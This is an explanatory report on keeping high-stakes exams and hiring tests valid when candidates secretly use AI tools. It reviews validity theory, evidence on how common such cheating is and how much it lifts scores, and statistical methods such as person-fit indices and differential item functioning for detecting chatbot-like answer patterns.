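# Keeping high-stakes assessments valid when candidates have hidden AI help

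## What a test score claims and how hidden help breaks the claim

A high-stakes assessment is an exam, test or interview whose result decides something important for the candidate, such as a university place, a professional licence or a job. The people who act on the result usually know little else about the candidate. A hospital that hires a newly qualified nurse has not watched that nurse at work, so it relies on a pass in a licensing exam. It trusts the pass because a testing body wrote the questions, supervised the candidates and marked their answers. Zara (2006) argued in *Defining Item Compromise* that anyone who uses a score has to be confident that it reflects the candidate's own knowledge, skill or ability.

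Test security aims to keep that confidence justified. It has long had to guard against crib sheets, whispering neighbours, hired stand-ins and stolen question papers. Now an AI system can also read a question off a screen, or pick it up through a microphone, and return an answer within seconds while the candidate appears to work alone. Hidden AI help is any use of an AI system during an assessment that breaks the rules and that the candidate conceals.

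The current edition of the profession's main reference work, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, dates from 2014 and predates such AI helpers. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes it with two other bodies, one of which is the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reported that respondents wanted a new edition to address AI. In June 2026, NCME's *President's Message* reported that the revision was on track for public comment in early fall. The concepts in the 2014 edition still fit hidden AI help rather well.

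### From a performance to a decision

The opening chapter of the *Standards*, *Validity*, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Validity is therefore a property of interpretations rather than of the test itself. The same exam can support a sound conclusion about one candidate and an unsound one about the next. The psychologist Samuel Messick had given the reason two decades earlier in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), writing that a score depends on the questions, the person responding, and the context.

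Validating a score means arguing for a conclusion, and the measurement theorist Michael Kane set out the steps of that argument. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences. Suppose a candidate for a nursing licence answers 160 of 200 questions correctly. *Scoring* turns the answers into a number, 80%. *Generalisation* treats that number as a sign of how the candidate would do on all the other questions the examiners could have asked. *Extrapolation* goes from performance on exam questions to performance on a ward. *Implications* link the result to a decision, in this case to grant the licence.

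Crooks, Kane and Cohen (1996), in *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments*, divided the argument into a chain of eight links. The first is administration, the conditions under which the candidate performs, which the four-step version takes for granted. They argued that the weakest link limits the whole chain, so further work on the strong ones may be wasted. Their examples of conditions that inflate a score include coaching on the specific tasks, resources not normally permitted, direct help during the assessment, and someone else's work presented as one's own.

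Hidden AI help enters at that first link, but the next few links can still hold. The marking is correct, and generalisation may well hold too, since a model that got 160 of these 200 questions right would probably do about as well on another 200. The argument fails at extrapolation, because the exam has measured the model's knowledge rather than the knowledge the nurse will use on the ward. Nobody can detect this failure from the score alone.

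### Variance that more questions will not remove

A construct is the ability or trait that an assessment is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance is systematic variation in scores that comes from anything else. Messick divided it into two kinds. *Construct-irrelevant difficulty* makes scores invalidly low, as when a science test in needlessly hard prose penalises poor readers. *Construct-irrelevant easiness* makes scores invalidly high. Messick had in mind unintended clues in a question's wording and material that some candidates happen to know already, but an AI that supplies the whole answer is a more extreme case.

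A toy model shows why this is worse than ordinary measurement error. Write a candidate's score as

$$X = \theta + h + e$$

where θ is ability, h is the boost from hidden help (zero for an honest candidate) and e is random error, such as lucky guesses. A longer test shrinks e, because good and bad luck cancel out. It does nothing to h if the help works equally well on every question. Messick's own phrase for the contamination was "excess reliable variance", and "reliable" is the important word: a helped candidate can look admirably consistent.

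The contamination can also look too small to worry about. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 1, we ignore e, and 8% of candidates, regardless of their ability, get a boost of two standard deviations. The variance of h is then 0.08 × 0.92 × 2², or about 0.29, and the correlation between score and ability falls from 1 to 1/√1.29, or about 0.88.

Even a small share of candidates with hidden help can matter a lot when a test selects people, because selection happens at the top of the ranking, where the helped candidates are. Suppose 1,000 candidates compete for 100 places, and 80 of them have hidden help good enough to put them above everyone else. Those 8% of candidates take 80% of the places. The 920 honest candidates share the other 20, so an honest candidate's chance of a place drops from one in ten to one in 46. If the 80 are otherwise typical, about eight of them would have won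 a place without help, and the other 72 each displace an honest candidate.

Weaker help still does a lot of damage. If ability in the toy model follows a normal curve, the 80 candidates take about 27 of the 100 places with a boost of one standard deviation and about 52 with a boost of two.

A pass mark spreads the harm differently. Take 1,000 candidates for a licence, of whom 700 could pass unaided, and again give 80 of them help that guarantees a pass. No honest candidate loses a licence. If the 80 are typical, 24 of them would have failed, and about 3% of the new licence-holders are unqualified. If all 80 sought help because they were going to fail, the figure is 80 out of 780, or about 10%. The people who pay are patients and clients, who were never in the competition. NCME's *Test Security for Large Scale Educational, Credentialing, and Workplace Testing* (2019) accordingly counts the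 public that relies on licensing exams for its safety among those whom security failures hurt. (Honest candidates can lose here as well, if the testing body sets its pass mark by looking at how the whole group scored.)

### Who does the thinking, and who is seen

Help can affect a score in several ways, which differ in whose thinking produced the answers and whom the examiner sees.

With hidden AI help, the candidate is visible and uses their own name, but a model produces the answers. With a human helper on an earpiece, the right person is also on camera, but the answers are somebody else's. A proxy test-taker is another person who takes all or part of the assessment in the candidate's name, so the person on view does the work under a false identity. Item preknowledge means having seen questions or answers before the test. The right person is present and has no outside contact, but answers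 from memory. Either somebody else worked out the answers earlier, or the candidate spent a week on a question that should have taken two minutes.

Most defences check only one of these facts. A passport check can stop a proxy but won't detect an earpiece. Cutting off the internet may block a chatbot, but a candidate can still use a memorised answer key. Candidates can also combine these routes. A proxy can consult a chatbot, and face-swapping software can make the proxy look like the candidate.

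Older lists of cheating methods include most forms of hidden help, but not AI. NCME names copying, cuing by administrators, impersonation, and the theft or exposure of test content. *Cheating*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, lists impersonation, collaboration, advance information and changing answers after the test, which is mostly a problem of corrupt staff because it requires access to the records. *Detecting Cheating Methods on Unproctored Internet Tests* (Sanz, Luzardo and colleagues, 2020) follows the International Test Commission in describing cheating as the use of unauthorised material or another person's help. AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. A chatbot is material, like a textbook, but it can give the help that used to come from another person, so the candidate no longer has to find an accomplice, pay them or trust them to keep quiet.

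Preknowledge need not involve dishonesty. In Messick's example, a sight-reading exercise happens to use a piece the musician has already practised, so the performance, though real, is not evidence of sight-reading. *Guidance for Test Takers taking High Stakes Exams* warns that a testing programme can still void the scores of candidates who used leaked content without fraudulent intent. Terms also vary. *Test Security*, from the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), uses "test collusion" for the sharing of materials or answers before or during a test, which covers both preknowledge and live help.

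### When the same help is legitimate

Messick calls the question of what is irrelevant to a construct "a tricky and contentious issue". For example, skill in explaining mathematical ideas may be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what examiners want to measure in a test of what American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power", which covers both knowing and communicating.

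The same applies to AI use. A translation agency that wants to know whether an applicant can translate a contract unaided has to keep machine translation out of the test. If the agency's staff spend their days correcting machine output, an applicant who does that well is showing the skill the agency will pay for. The *Validity* chapter makes a similar distinction in general terms. In a test of mathematical reasoning, it matters whether candidates are reasoning, but for some other constructs only a correct solution counts.

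So the construct determines whether AI help distorts the meaning of a score, and the rules determine whether using it is cheating. A test's rules may not match its construct. An employer might ban AI from a coding test although its programmers use AI every day. A candidate who secretly uses it is still cheating, and outranks candidates who obeyed the ban and so worked under different conditions. Another employer might allow AI in a test meant to measure unaided skill. Using it isn't cheating, but the scores don't support the employer's conclusions about that skill.

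Unaided ability may stop mattering in some jobs once everyone has the tool at work, but that is a claim about the construct the test should measure, and its proponents have to defend it for each job. A nursing board could answer that nurses need knowledge of their own to notice when a tool's advice is wrong. Where the argument succeeds, it makes sense to redesign the task and change the rules for everybody. Lifting the ban on AI but keeping the old questions would not be enough, because if one model answers all of them for all candidates, the scores bunch together and carry no information about any candidate.

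### Deterrence, prevention and detection

*When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025), written from the company behind the online Duolingo English Test, describes test security as deterrence, prevention and detection. Deterrence means making cheating seem not worth the risk. Caveon, a test-security company, distinguishes specific deterrence, which targets a person who has already broken a rule, from general deterrence, which discourages everyone else through the threat of penalties. Prevention means removing the opportunity to cheat. The 1999 edition of the *Standards*, as quoted in a handout titled *Test Security*, called for reasonable efforts at "eliminating opportunities for test takers to attain scores by fraudulent means". Detection means looking for evidence that cheating took place.

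A single security measure can fit more than one category. Sanz and colleagues count as prevention the warning that successful candidates will have to repeat a similar task under supervision, though it works by persuading candidates not to cheat. A webcam can discourage one candidate, obstruct another and record a third. After detection, somebody has to investigate the suspicion and resolve it, possibly by closing the case with no finding. NCME treats this stage as part of any full security system.

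A detector typically gives each candidate a number, and the testing body flags everyone above a chosen threshold. Here is an invented result for the same 1,000 candidates:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had hidden help | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Honest | 9 | 911 | 920 |

The true positive rate is the share of cheating candidates whom the detector flags, here 60 of 80, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of honest candidates whom it flags, here 9 of 920, or about 1%. Belzak and colleagues report roughly the same false positive rate for Duolingo's detector of copy-typing (typing out text from another source instead of composing it). Human proctors review each flag from this detector before anyone acts on it. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged candidates who did cheat, here 60 of 69, and it depends on how common cheating is as well as on the detector.

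Statisticians often call the false positive rate the type I error rate and the true positive rate power. Calculating either rate requires knowing who really cheated. Sanz and colleagues knew this because they simulated their candidates, 13,000 honest and 78,000 cheating. Testing bodies rarely know which real candidates cheated, so any published rate is only as reliable as the method used to separate honest cases from the others.

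Both rates depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more cheating but also flags more honest people. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random cheating case above a random honest one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The table's 80 helped and 920 honest candidates form 73,600 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 means the detector scores the helped candidate higher in about 66,000 of them.

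A detector's AUROC may overstate how useful it is in practice, because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag far more honest candidates than a testing body could accept. If the detector scores of honest and cheating candidates follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 and a threshold that flags 1% of honest candidates catches only about 30% of those who cheat.

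## How common hidden help is and how far it moves scores

How much hidden help damages an assessment depends on how many candidates use it and how much each of them gains. Both are hard to measure, because people who cheat have good reason to hide it, and a researcher who sees only average scores can't tell a large gain for a few people from a small gain for many.

### Counting people who would rather not be counted

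The simplest method is to count confirmed cases, where a testing body caught a candidate and could prove the cheating. This gives an underestimate. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, the detector flagged 60 of the 80 who had help. If investigators could prove half of those 60 cases, the testing body would report 3% cheating when the true rate was 8%. A better detector can also double the count from one year to the next, even if candidates' behavior hasn't changed.

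Counting flags instead of proven cases can overstate cheating. If only 10 of the 1,000 had cheated, the same detector would flag seven or eight of them and about ten honest people, so the number of flags would exceed the number of cheaters by more than two thirds.

Researchers can also ask applicants whether they used AI. Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, surveyed 5,675 job applicants in the third quarter of 2024. Fewer than 3% said they had used only generative AI, but up to 19% said they had used it together with other tools such as search engines. Reported use was higher in a second sample of 3,356 applicants a year later. Applicants who first read a warning reported less use, which could mean they cheated less or were less willing to admit it.

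Self-reports mostly underestimate hidden help too, because people deny using it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those with clear patterns of AI use said they hadn't used it. The wording of a question can also inflate estimates. Published estimates of student cheating run from under 10% to nearly 100%, and *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) points out that many surveys ask whether a student has *ever* cheated, so a yes might mean cheating on one question in a whole college career.

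Indirect questioning is designed to get around denial. In one common form, the list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus "I used AI in an exam that banned it". If the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.25, the estimate is that about 25% of people have done it, and no individual has had to admit it. However, with 1,000 respondents and a standard deviation of about one statement, the margin of error is around 12 percentage points, compared with about three for a direct question. Careless answers can also bias the result in either direction. Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys designed to reduce embarrassment that put AI cheating among college students at 20% to 34%, but these don't show whether a student cheated once or every week.

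The remaining method ignores who cheated and compares supervised with unsupervised scores. If a share *p* of candidates cheat and each gains *g* on average, the mean rises by

$$\Delta = p \times g$$

An average rise of 0.2 standard deviations could therefore come from 10% of candidates gaining two standard deviations each, or from 40% gaining half of one. The method overestimates the effect of hidden help if unsupervised candidates do better for honest reasons, such as feeling less anxious when nobody is watching. It underestimates the effect if noise at home distracts candidates, or if some of the supervised group got help without the invigilator noticing.

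### The evidence from before chatbots

*A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) pooled 109 comparisons of supervised and unsupervised scores from 49 studies with 100,434 participants. Unsupervised scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31). The gap was significantly smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to find online. That points to cheating, since nerves about being supervised ought to affect both kinds of task.

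There was much less evidence on ranking. In an earlier version of the paper, Steger and colleagues reported that only five studies, with 1,280 participants, allowed them to check whether people ranked similarly in both settings. The correlation was 0.58, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.78, so the match could be anywhere from fairly poor to good.

The pandemic gave Chan and Ahn better evidence on how unsupervised exams rank students. In spring 2020, students at a large Midwestern university took in-person exams in the first half of the semester and unsupervised online exams in the second. Chan and Ahn correlated students' average scores in the two formats, using data from 1,998 students in 18 courses. The pooled correlation was 0.59. The correlation was positive in every course and did not vary significantly with question type, field or course level.

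The two halves of a semester cover different material, so their scores would not correlate perfectly even in a semester taught entirely in person. Chan and Ahn had data from such semesters for nine of the courses, and the correlation between halves was 0.74. In spring 2020 the correlation for the same nine courses was 0.63, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Chan and Ahn then checked for signs that students who had done badly in person had cheated online. If they had, their in-person scores should have predicted their online scores poorly, and the line relating the two should have flattened at the low end. The line didn't flatten, and Chan and Ahn concluded that cheating was either uncommon or ineffective, and more likely ineffective.

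Newton (2023), in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same project. Chan and Ahn's supplementary material showed that online scores were 0.4 standard deviations higher, and 0.7 higher for multiple-choice exams. Chan and Ahn had set averages aside because they held that an instructor can always move the grade boundaries, and that the important question is whether the same students score highest. Newton also cited a review in which roughly a quarter of students admitted cheating in online exams.

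A correlation of 0.59 still leaves room for a lot of cheating. In the toy model from the previous section, giving 17% of students a boost of two standard deviations, regardless of ability, is enough to lower the correlation from 0.74 to 0.59. (With the nine-course figures, the share is about 11%.) The boost also raises the average by about a third of a standard deviation, not far from Newton's 0.4, and it produces no bend, because strong and weak students cheat equally often. The data are therefore consistent both with one student in six cheating very successfully and with nobody cheating while a chaotic semester made the online exams a noisier measure.

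The more recent *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection* covers 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces who took one battery of ability tests at home and two under supervision. Scores from the home tests agreed with the supervised scores about as well as the two sets of supervised scores agreed with each other. This is somewhat reassuring, but the candidates had to sit supervised tests anyway, which may have made cheating at home seem pointless.

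The main reason to doubt that the older findings still hold is Chan and Ahn's own explanation for them. They argued that students who feel the need to cheat usually don't know the material, and so can't make good use of a textbook or search engine during an exam. A chatbot removes that obstacle, because the student no longer has to know where to look or what the answer looks like. The students in their data did not have access to ChatGPT, as SciTechDaily noted in its report. Chan and Ahn called for a rethink of online assessment in light of ChatGPT.

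Tasks with answers that are hard to look up, which Steger and colleagues considered safer, no longer protect a test either. Early chatbots were poor at quantitative reasoning tests. On one commercial test, GPT-4 scored at the 12th percentile and OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, at the 95th, according to Shaban, Rose and Reid, researchers at the test vendor Podium. The psychologist Louis Hickman tested o1 on pre-employment assessments and concluded, in Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025), that few if any unsupervised tests would remain safe. Models have improved a great deal since then.

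*Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (Times Higher Education, 2026) covers a think-tank report, also by Newton, based on information requests to 120 UK universities in 2024. The report found that 78% used remote online exams that counted towards a degree, only 10% supervised all of them online, and 70% planned to keep unsupervised ones.

### What students gain

Candidates who use a strong AI model don't necessarily score well. *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* (Serban, Ketenci and Sokol, 2026) describes a crossover experiment in a graduate course on time series analysis in spring 2025. The researchers randomly split the class into two cohorts, and 112 students completed the course. One cohort could use AI in the first midterm and the other in the second. Everyone could consult course materials.

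On the first midterm, the medians did not differ significantly (p = 0.25). On the second, the group with AI had a significantly higher median (p = 0.02). Comparing each student's scores on the two exams showed no benefit from AI, because both cohorts did better on the second exam. Heavier use of AI did not predict better scores either. Serban and colleagues suggest that the second cohort had learned from the first how to use the tools.

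The result for the second midterm is less reliable than it sounds because the paper's text and table conflict at the lower quartile. According to the text, the AI group scored higher at both the lower and upper quartiles, and the confidence intervals at the lower quartile don't overlap. In the table, those intervals do overlap, and the AI group's is the lower of the two.

More importantly, this was permitted help under conditions that made it awkward. Software recorded the students' screens, nobody could copy and paste, and the rules told students to treat AI as an assistant and check its output. A candidate cheating at home has none of these handicaps. Serban and colleagues themselves cite an earlier experiment, on graduate bioprocess engineering exams, in which access to AI raised scores by an average of 36%. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school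 students, in which access to GPT-4 improved performance on maths practice by 48%. (The same students then did 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it.)

Rismanchian and colleagues' study comes closest to showing hidden AI help in a real assessment. They used records from ALEKS, an online maths platform whose placement test decides which course new students enter at more than 400 American colleges. Some students sit the test in a supervised centre and others sit it alone. Some questions are word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot. Others require the student to read and manipulate an on-screen graph, which was much harder to give to a chatbot. If students were using AI, their responses to word problems should have changed relative to their responses to graph problems after ChatGPT's release, but only in unsupervised tests.

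Over the eleven quarters after the release, unsupervised students' response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems, while supervised students' times showed no such change. To study correctness, Rismanchian and colleagues used questions that the platform assigned at random. The odds of a right answer on a word problem, relative to graph problems, rose by 85% without supervision and fell by 25% under supervision. The researchers attribute the fall to students having learned less while practising with AI.

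In percentage terms, suppose 60% of students used to get a word problem right and results on graph problems did not change. After eleven quarters, about 74% of unsupervised students would get the word problem right, compared with about 53% of supervised students. A college that looked only at the unsupervised results would have thought its applicants were improving when their real knowledge had declined.

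The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The 85% is based on just 3,223 answers, nobody observed AI use directly, and four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. On the other hand, any AI help on the graph problems would make the measured gap too small. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that these problems are a weaker control every year, because newer models can read images and operate a browser.

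### What job applicants gain

The largest hiring study, Dabdoub and Pool's *Testing After ChatGPT*, found that applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test barely changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The small changes went in both directions. Akhtar (2026), in *Can Candidates Use AI to Cheat on Assessments, and Does It Matter?*, a guide from the assessment vendor Deeper Signals, adds that the data covered more than a million applicants and the 27 months on either side of the release. According to Akhtar, Dabdoub and Pool say scores barely changed because a tight time limit on one cognitive test, and personality questions that appear one at a time, make it harder to copy questions into another tool.

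That explanation is plausible and would also reconcile the result with the one from ALEKS. But 27 months from November 2022 ends in early 2025, so nearly all of these applicants took their tests before reasoning models such as o1 were in common use. An average can also hide large gains by a few applicants. If 5% of applicants had gained a full standard deviation each, the mean would have risen by only 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

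Podium's figures for ability tests are far larger. In a matched comparison of 2,194 sessions in Australia, Shaban and colleagues found that candidates whose camera was on scored 0.52 standard deviations lower on verbal questions and 0.63 lower on numerical ones than unsupervised candidates. Podium sells the camera checks, and some of the gap may have causes other than cheating because the two groups applied to different employers.

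Employers prefer some answers on personality tests, even though none are right or wrong. Akhtar describes a 2024 experiment by Phillips and Robie with 655 business students and several language models, using tests of integrity and conscientiousness. When the test asked for a rating of one statement at a time, ChatGPT models produced more favourable profiles than the students did. They had less success with forced-choice questions, which ask the candidate to pick between two equally flattering statements. (Deeper Signals sells a forced-choice test.) The experiment compared the model's score with the average student's, so the difference is an upper limit on what a candidate might gain, not a measure of what candidates do gain.

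Situational judgement tests describe a problem at work and ask what the candidate would do. Talogy, another vendor, puts the forced-choice kind among the formats most at risk, alongside traditional ability tests. Forced choice helps protect another kind of test, but a situational judgement question usually has a best answer in the scoring key, and a model can find it. In *Does ChatGPT Have Any Impact on Casper?*, Acuity Insights argues that candidates who consult AI may run out of time on Casper, its own timed test of this type, which blocks pasting and changes its scenarios. The argument is reasonable, but it is based on the test's design rather than a measured effect.

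There is even less evidence on recorded video interviews, where the candidate answers set questions to a camera. Virginia Tech lists interviews among the assessments on which models score well, but gives no figure for how much a candidate gains by reading a model's answer aloud.

How AI help affects the ranking of candidates depends on who benefits. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, modelled applicants who use AI to improve what an evaluator sees, and showed that access can increase or reduce the evaluator's mistakes. If AI lifts weak applicants to the level of strong ones, the evaluator can no longer tell them apart, but if experts gain more from it than novices, the gap widens and screening gets easier. On a multiple-choice test where the model is right, it's hard to see what an expert could add. An open-ended task leaves more room for expertise, at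 least while the model still makes mistakes an expert would catch. This all assumes that everyone has access. When help is hidden, only people willing to break the rules have it, and they outscore equally able people who aren't.

### Do many cheat and few gain?

Shaban and colleagues offer a comforting summary of more than 106,000 Podium test sessions. Roughly one unsupervised candidate in five behaved in ways consistent with attempted cheating, but only about one in twenty gained a meaningful advantage. The rest, on this account, wrote a bad prompt, got a wrong answer or ran out of time. Robie and colleagues' survey seems to agree, since applicants who reported using AI did not have systematically different scores for job fit. (If weaker applicants are the ones who turn to AI, though, equal scores are what a successful boost would look like.)

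The one-in-five figure probably includes some innocent people, because the behavioural signs include leaving the test window and answering at an irregular pace, which honest candidates also do. Some of the gap between that figure and one in twenty may therefore not be failed cheating. The one-in-twenty figure may also miss some of the most capable cheats, since the software can't detect a candidate who photographs the screen with a phone, as Shaban and colleagues acknowledge.

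Podium's camera result is also hard to reconcile with only one in twenty candidates cheating successfully. For 5% of candidates to produce a gap of 0.52 standard deviations, each would have to gain more than ten standard deviations, which is implausible. If each gained a more realistic two standard deviations, about a quarter of candidates would have to be cheating successfully. Either most of the camera gap comes from something else, or successful cheating is much more common than one in twenty.

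Shaban and colleagues also report that a short message about monitoring cut the share of highly suspicious sessions from 6.5% to 1.9%, while average scores moved by less than 0.08 standard deviations. The average would have dropped by only about 0.05 standard deviations even if the deterred 4.6% had each been gaining a full standard deviation from hidden help, so the small change doesn't show that the help was ineffective.

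The claim may have been roughly right for timed tests and the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but it is not a safe assumption now. Current models give wrong answers much less often, and a clumsy prompt matters less. The remaining protection is the time limit, which works only while sending a question to the model and getting an answer back takes longer than the candidate can spare. With software that reads the screen automatically, this takes almost no time.

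Hidden help would matter even if only one in twenty candidates used it. In the earlier competition for 100 places, 50 candidates who each gained one standard deviation would take about 18 places, instead of the five they would have won without help.

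## Detecting help from the pattern of answers

A single multiple-choice answer reveals almost nothing about who chose it, but a set of forty reveals more. People tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, and two people who work separately seldom make all the same mistakes. Psychometricians developed statistics based on these two regularities long before chatbots existed. A person-fit statistic measures how far a candidate's right and wrong answers depart from the pattern expected for someone of that ability. An answer similarity index tests whether two sets of answers agree more than independent work would explain. Both need only the answer sheets, so a testing body can apply them months after an exam, even if it recorded no video or response times.

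### The pattern an honest candidate produces

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from a person's ability and an item's properties, an item being a single question or task. The simplest is the Rasch model, in which only ability θ and difficulty b matter:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Ability (θ) and difficulty (b) share one scale. A candidate whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. A candidate with θ = 0.6 has a 93% chance on an easy item with b = −2 and a 20% chance on a hard one with b = 2. Models with more parameters add a minimum chance of success from guessing and a slope for how sharply the item separates weak candidates from strong ones.

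The oldest way to check a pattern is to count Guttman errors, which doesn't require the formula. A Guttman error is a pair of items in which the candidate missed the easier one and got the harder one right. If five items are ordered from easy to hard, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the pattern 11100 has no errors and 11010 has one. The pattern 00111 has six, because each of the two missed easy items pairs with each of the three harder items the candidate got right. With r right answers on J items, the maximum is r(J − r), here 3 × 2 = 6. Dividing the count G by this maximum gives a normalised index, G*, that runs from 0 to 1. A related index, U3, gives more weight to pairs far apart in difficulty, and ZU3 is its standardised form.

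The most widely used statistic based on IRT, l_z, asks how probable the whole pattern is. If X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the model's probability of a right answer, then

$$l = \sum_i \left[X_i \ln P_i + (1 - X_i)\ln(1 - P_i)\right], \qquad l_z = \frac{l - E(l)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(l)}}$$

Suppose the five items have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Any candidate with three right answers gets the same ability estimate, about 0.6, whichever three they are. A candidate of that ability gets only the three easiest items right (11100) about 24% of the time and only the three hardest (00111) about 0.06% of the time, so the second pattern is about 400 times less likely. Large negative values of l_z mean misfit, and l_z is 1.0 for the first pattern and −4.4 for the second.

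There is a snag in turning l_z into a false positive rate. The testing body doesn't know θ and has to estimate it from the same answers, which makes the answers look more typical than they are. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives a short derivation of the standard correction, which Snijders published in 2001. It replaces the variance in the formula with a smaller one:

$$\text{Var}(l) - \frac{\left(\sum_i P_i' w_i\right)^2}{I}, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{P_i}{1 - P_i}$$

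Here P′ is the rate at which P rises with ability, and I is the information the test gives about ability, which in the Rasch model is the sum of P(1 − P). Psychometricians call the corrected statistic l_z*. Without the correction, a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest candidates flags fewer and misses more cheating.

The size of the correction depends on the candidate's ability. On the five difficulties above, it removes about 4% of the variance for a candidate with θ = 0.6, but about three quarters for one with θ = 3, who would be expected to get 91% of the items right. The uncorrected statistic is therefore least sensitive for high scorers, including candidates who score highly because they have good hidden help.

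### Chatbots that missed the easy questions

Person-fit statistics can detect a chatbot only if it tends to miss different questions than people do. The difference was extreme with an early model, ChatGPT 3.5. *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams* (Sorenson and Hanson, 2024) compared it with students on 20 exams. The exams came from five semesters and contained nearly 1,000 questions, according to Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used* (2024). ChatGPT's total scores were similar to students' scores, but on some attempts it got every easier question wrong and every hard one right.

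Even so, the ordinary statistics, such as outfit, did not separate ChatGPT from the students well. Outfit averages the squared gap between each answer and the model's prediction, scaled so that 1 is typical. In the five-item example, missing the easiest item contributes 13.5 to that average. Sorenson and Hanson got a much clearer separation when they fixed the ability scale on the questions most students got right and then refitted the rest. At a threshold that caught every ChatGPT script, the false positive rate was below 0.1 on most of the exams, and the AUROC was above 0.9 on nearly all.

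The university's announcement called the false positive rate "almost zero", a stronger claim than the published summary supports. A rate of 0.1 would flag 92 of the 920 honest candidates in the earlier example, alongside the 80 who had help. Hanson told Inside Higher Ed that the method was probably not worth the effort for an individual teacher, though a testing company might use it to see how common the problem is.

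Strugatski and Alexandron (2025), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, tested the same idea with better models and simpler statistics. They used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students and 20 items from the quantitative part of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 candidates. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered both tests 20 times. The researchers mixed each chatbot's 20 scripts with 380 human ones, so that 5% of the scripts came from a chatbot, and compared the two groups on four person-fit statistics (G, G*, U3 and ZU3). In all 24 comparisons, the chatbots showed significantly more misfit than the humans.

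An index can differ significantly between groups and still be unreliable for flagging individuals. Strugatski and Alexandron don't report how many individuals each index would catch, but their test statistics correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.95 or more on the chemistry test and only about 0.8 to 0.9 on the entrance exam. As noted earlier, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can miss most cheats at a tolerable false positive rate. The cases in their study were also the easiest to detect, because the chatbot had answered every item. They add that a learning disability can also produce misfit.

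The three chatbots also differed from one another, and which one stood out depended on the test, so there is no single "AI pattern" to look for.

### Finding the items where people and chatbots differ

The same group later studied questions rather than candidates. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied a method that test developers use to find biased questions. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people from two groups who are equally able overall have different chances of getting it right. For example, a maths question in difficult English may be harder for second-language speakers than for native speakers who are equally good at maths. Zeinfeld and colleagues treated humans as one group and chatbots as the other.

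For each item they fitted a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 (R \times G)$$

R is the respondent's score on all the other items, and G is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a person. If β₂ differs from zero, chatbots have an advantage or disadvantage on that item compared with people who did equally well on the rest. If β₃ differs from zero, the size of that gap changes with ability. The researchers flagged an item when the effect was statistically significant and improved the model's fit by at least a set amount.

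They used the same chemistry test and a 40-item version of the entrance exam. They added GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to the three older chatbots, again with 20 runs each. The regression flagged ten items on each test. In chemistry, chatbots did better than comparable students on items 12, 16, 17 and 19, and worse on items 5, 6, 7, 14, 15 and 22.

The chatbots and the students had similar averages on the chemistry test, about 76% and 71%, but their results differed widely on some questions. On item 17, about the conservation of matter, the chatbots got 98% right and the students 48%. On item 15, a gas-volume problem, the chatbots got 37% and the students 78%. Two chemistry experts concluded that the chatbots did well where a formal rule determines the answer, and avoided wrong options written to catch common student misconceptions. The chatbots did worse on diagrams that leave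 things out by convention, subtly worded questions and long calculations.

With so many comparisons, some flags could arise by chance, so the researchers ran a placebo test. They repeated the analysis 50 times for each test, replacing the chatbots with a random sample of humans each time, so any flag had to be false. The regression produced no flags on the entrance exam, but in chemistry it repeatedly flagged items 5, 9 and 10, which barely distinguished good students from weak ones. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring such items, which casts doubt on item 5 in the main result. Mantel–Haenszel, a simpler and more common DIF method, produced many more false flags.

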